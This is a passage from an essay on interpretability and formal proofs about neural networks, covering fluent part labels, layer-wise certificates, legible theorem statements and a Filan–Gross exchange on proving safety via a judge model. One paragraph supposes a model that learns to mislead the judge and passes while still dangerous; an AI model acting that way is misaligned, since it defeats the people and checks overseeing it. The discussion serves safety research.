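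Being able to label a part is not strong evidence of learned structure either. Ladner and Althoff cite Heap and colleagues (2026), who found that labels for networks with random weights score about as well on automated tests as labels for trained networks. A list of fluent labels is therefore poor evidence for Explanatory Optimism, but the finding doesn't refute it, because better methods may find parts that people can name more reliably.

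The certificates also can't serve as a proof about a whole model, because each covers only one layer and inputs close to one sentence. To combine them, the box certified for each layer would have to contain everything the previous layer can produce. The boxes are not yet large enough, and for the sixth layer of GPT-2 they would have to be about five times as large. Even then, a stand-in could lack a feature for some unsafe behaviour, and people reading its labels would have no sign of it.

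### Legible theorems with illegible proofs

The statement of the theorem is the one place where human concepts are indispensable. Someone has to choose what counts as a right answer, how to score it and which inputs to cover. A proof checker needs these choices as input but cannot test whether they are sensible, so even a short proof can be useless if it proves a property nobody cares about.

A theorem's statement can be legible even when its proof is not. Few people will read Seed-Prover's 4,357-line proof, but anyone who understands the problem and trusts Lean can accept that the theorem is true. They must still check that the formal statement expresses what they mean, since Lean checks only the proof.

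A suitable theorem is much harder to state for a language model. Filan told Gross that it was not obvious what one would want to prove about a very large model. Gross thought that proving anything at all was a much bigger problem. He suggested starting with how well the model predicts text. For safety, one could use a second model to check whether an output is of a dangerous kind, such as instructions for making a bomb. The theorem would state that the second model classifies the first model's outputs as not dangerous on all, or nearly all, sequences up to a certain length.

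With this approach, the second model's weights become part of the theorem. Anyone can read the words "the judge answers no", but the exact condition they stand for is as hard to understand as the network under study. A model that learned to mislead the judge could satisfy the theorem and still be dangerous.

Gross replied that one would not need to trust the judge very much. A sufficiently compact proof would show which parts of the model are responsible for the judge's verdict, and he hoped that the same parts would be relevant to safety itself. Filan took this to mean that one could read the proof to find out whether outputs look good because they are good or for some worse reason, and Gross agreed. Gross based his hope on a general link between compression and generalisation, which he called a trend or hypothesis.

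His answer works only if a person can read the proof, or a program can translate it into something a person can read. A crude statement can be enough if the proof is legible, because the proof may reveal what the statement leaves out. Otherwise, the statement has to include everything people care about. The case for requiring human-legible understanding is therefore strongest when people have trouble saying precisely what they want.

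An illegible proof still gives full assurance of the property it proves, even if it comes from a system nobody trusts, because the checker would reject any false step.

A proof establishes only the statement that someone formalised. Suppose a checked proof shows that a network finds the largest of four numbers at least 95 percent of the time. Only one sequence in 4,096 has a maximum below 8, so the network could fail on all of these and the theorem would still be true. Gross told Filan that these networks tend to perform worse when the maximum is very small, because such sequences are rare in training. Someone who knows how the network learned might think to check them, whereas someone who has only the proof would first have to come up with the question, then state and prove another theorem.

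An illegible proof is also of little help when a bound unexpectedly fails. Wu and colleagues could not tell from the near-zero bounds for some of the group multiplication networks whether those networks were inaccurate, noisy or using a different algorithm. They had to look for the cause in the weights, and they knew what to look for because they understood how the other networks worked.
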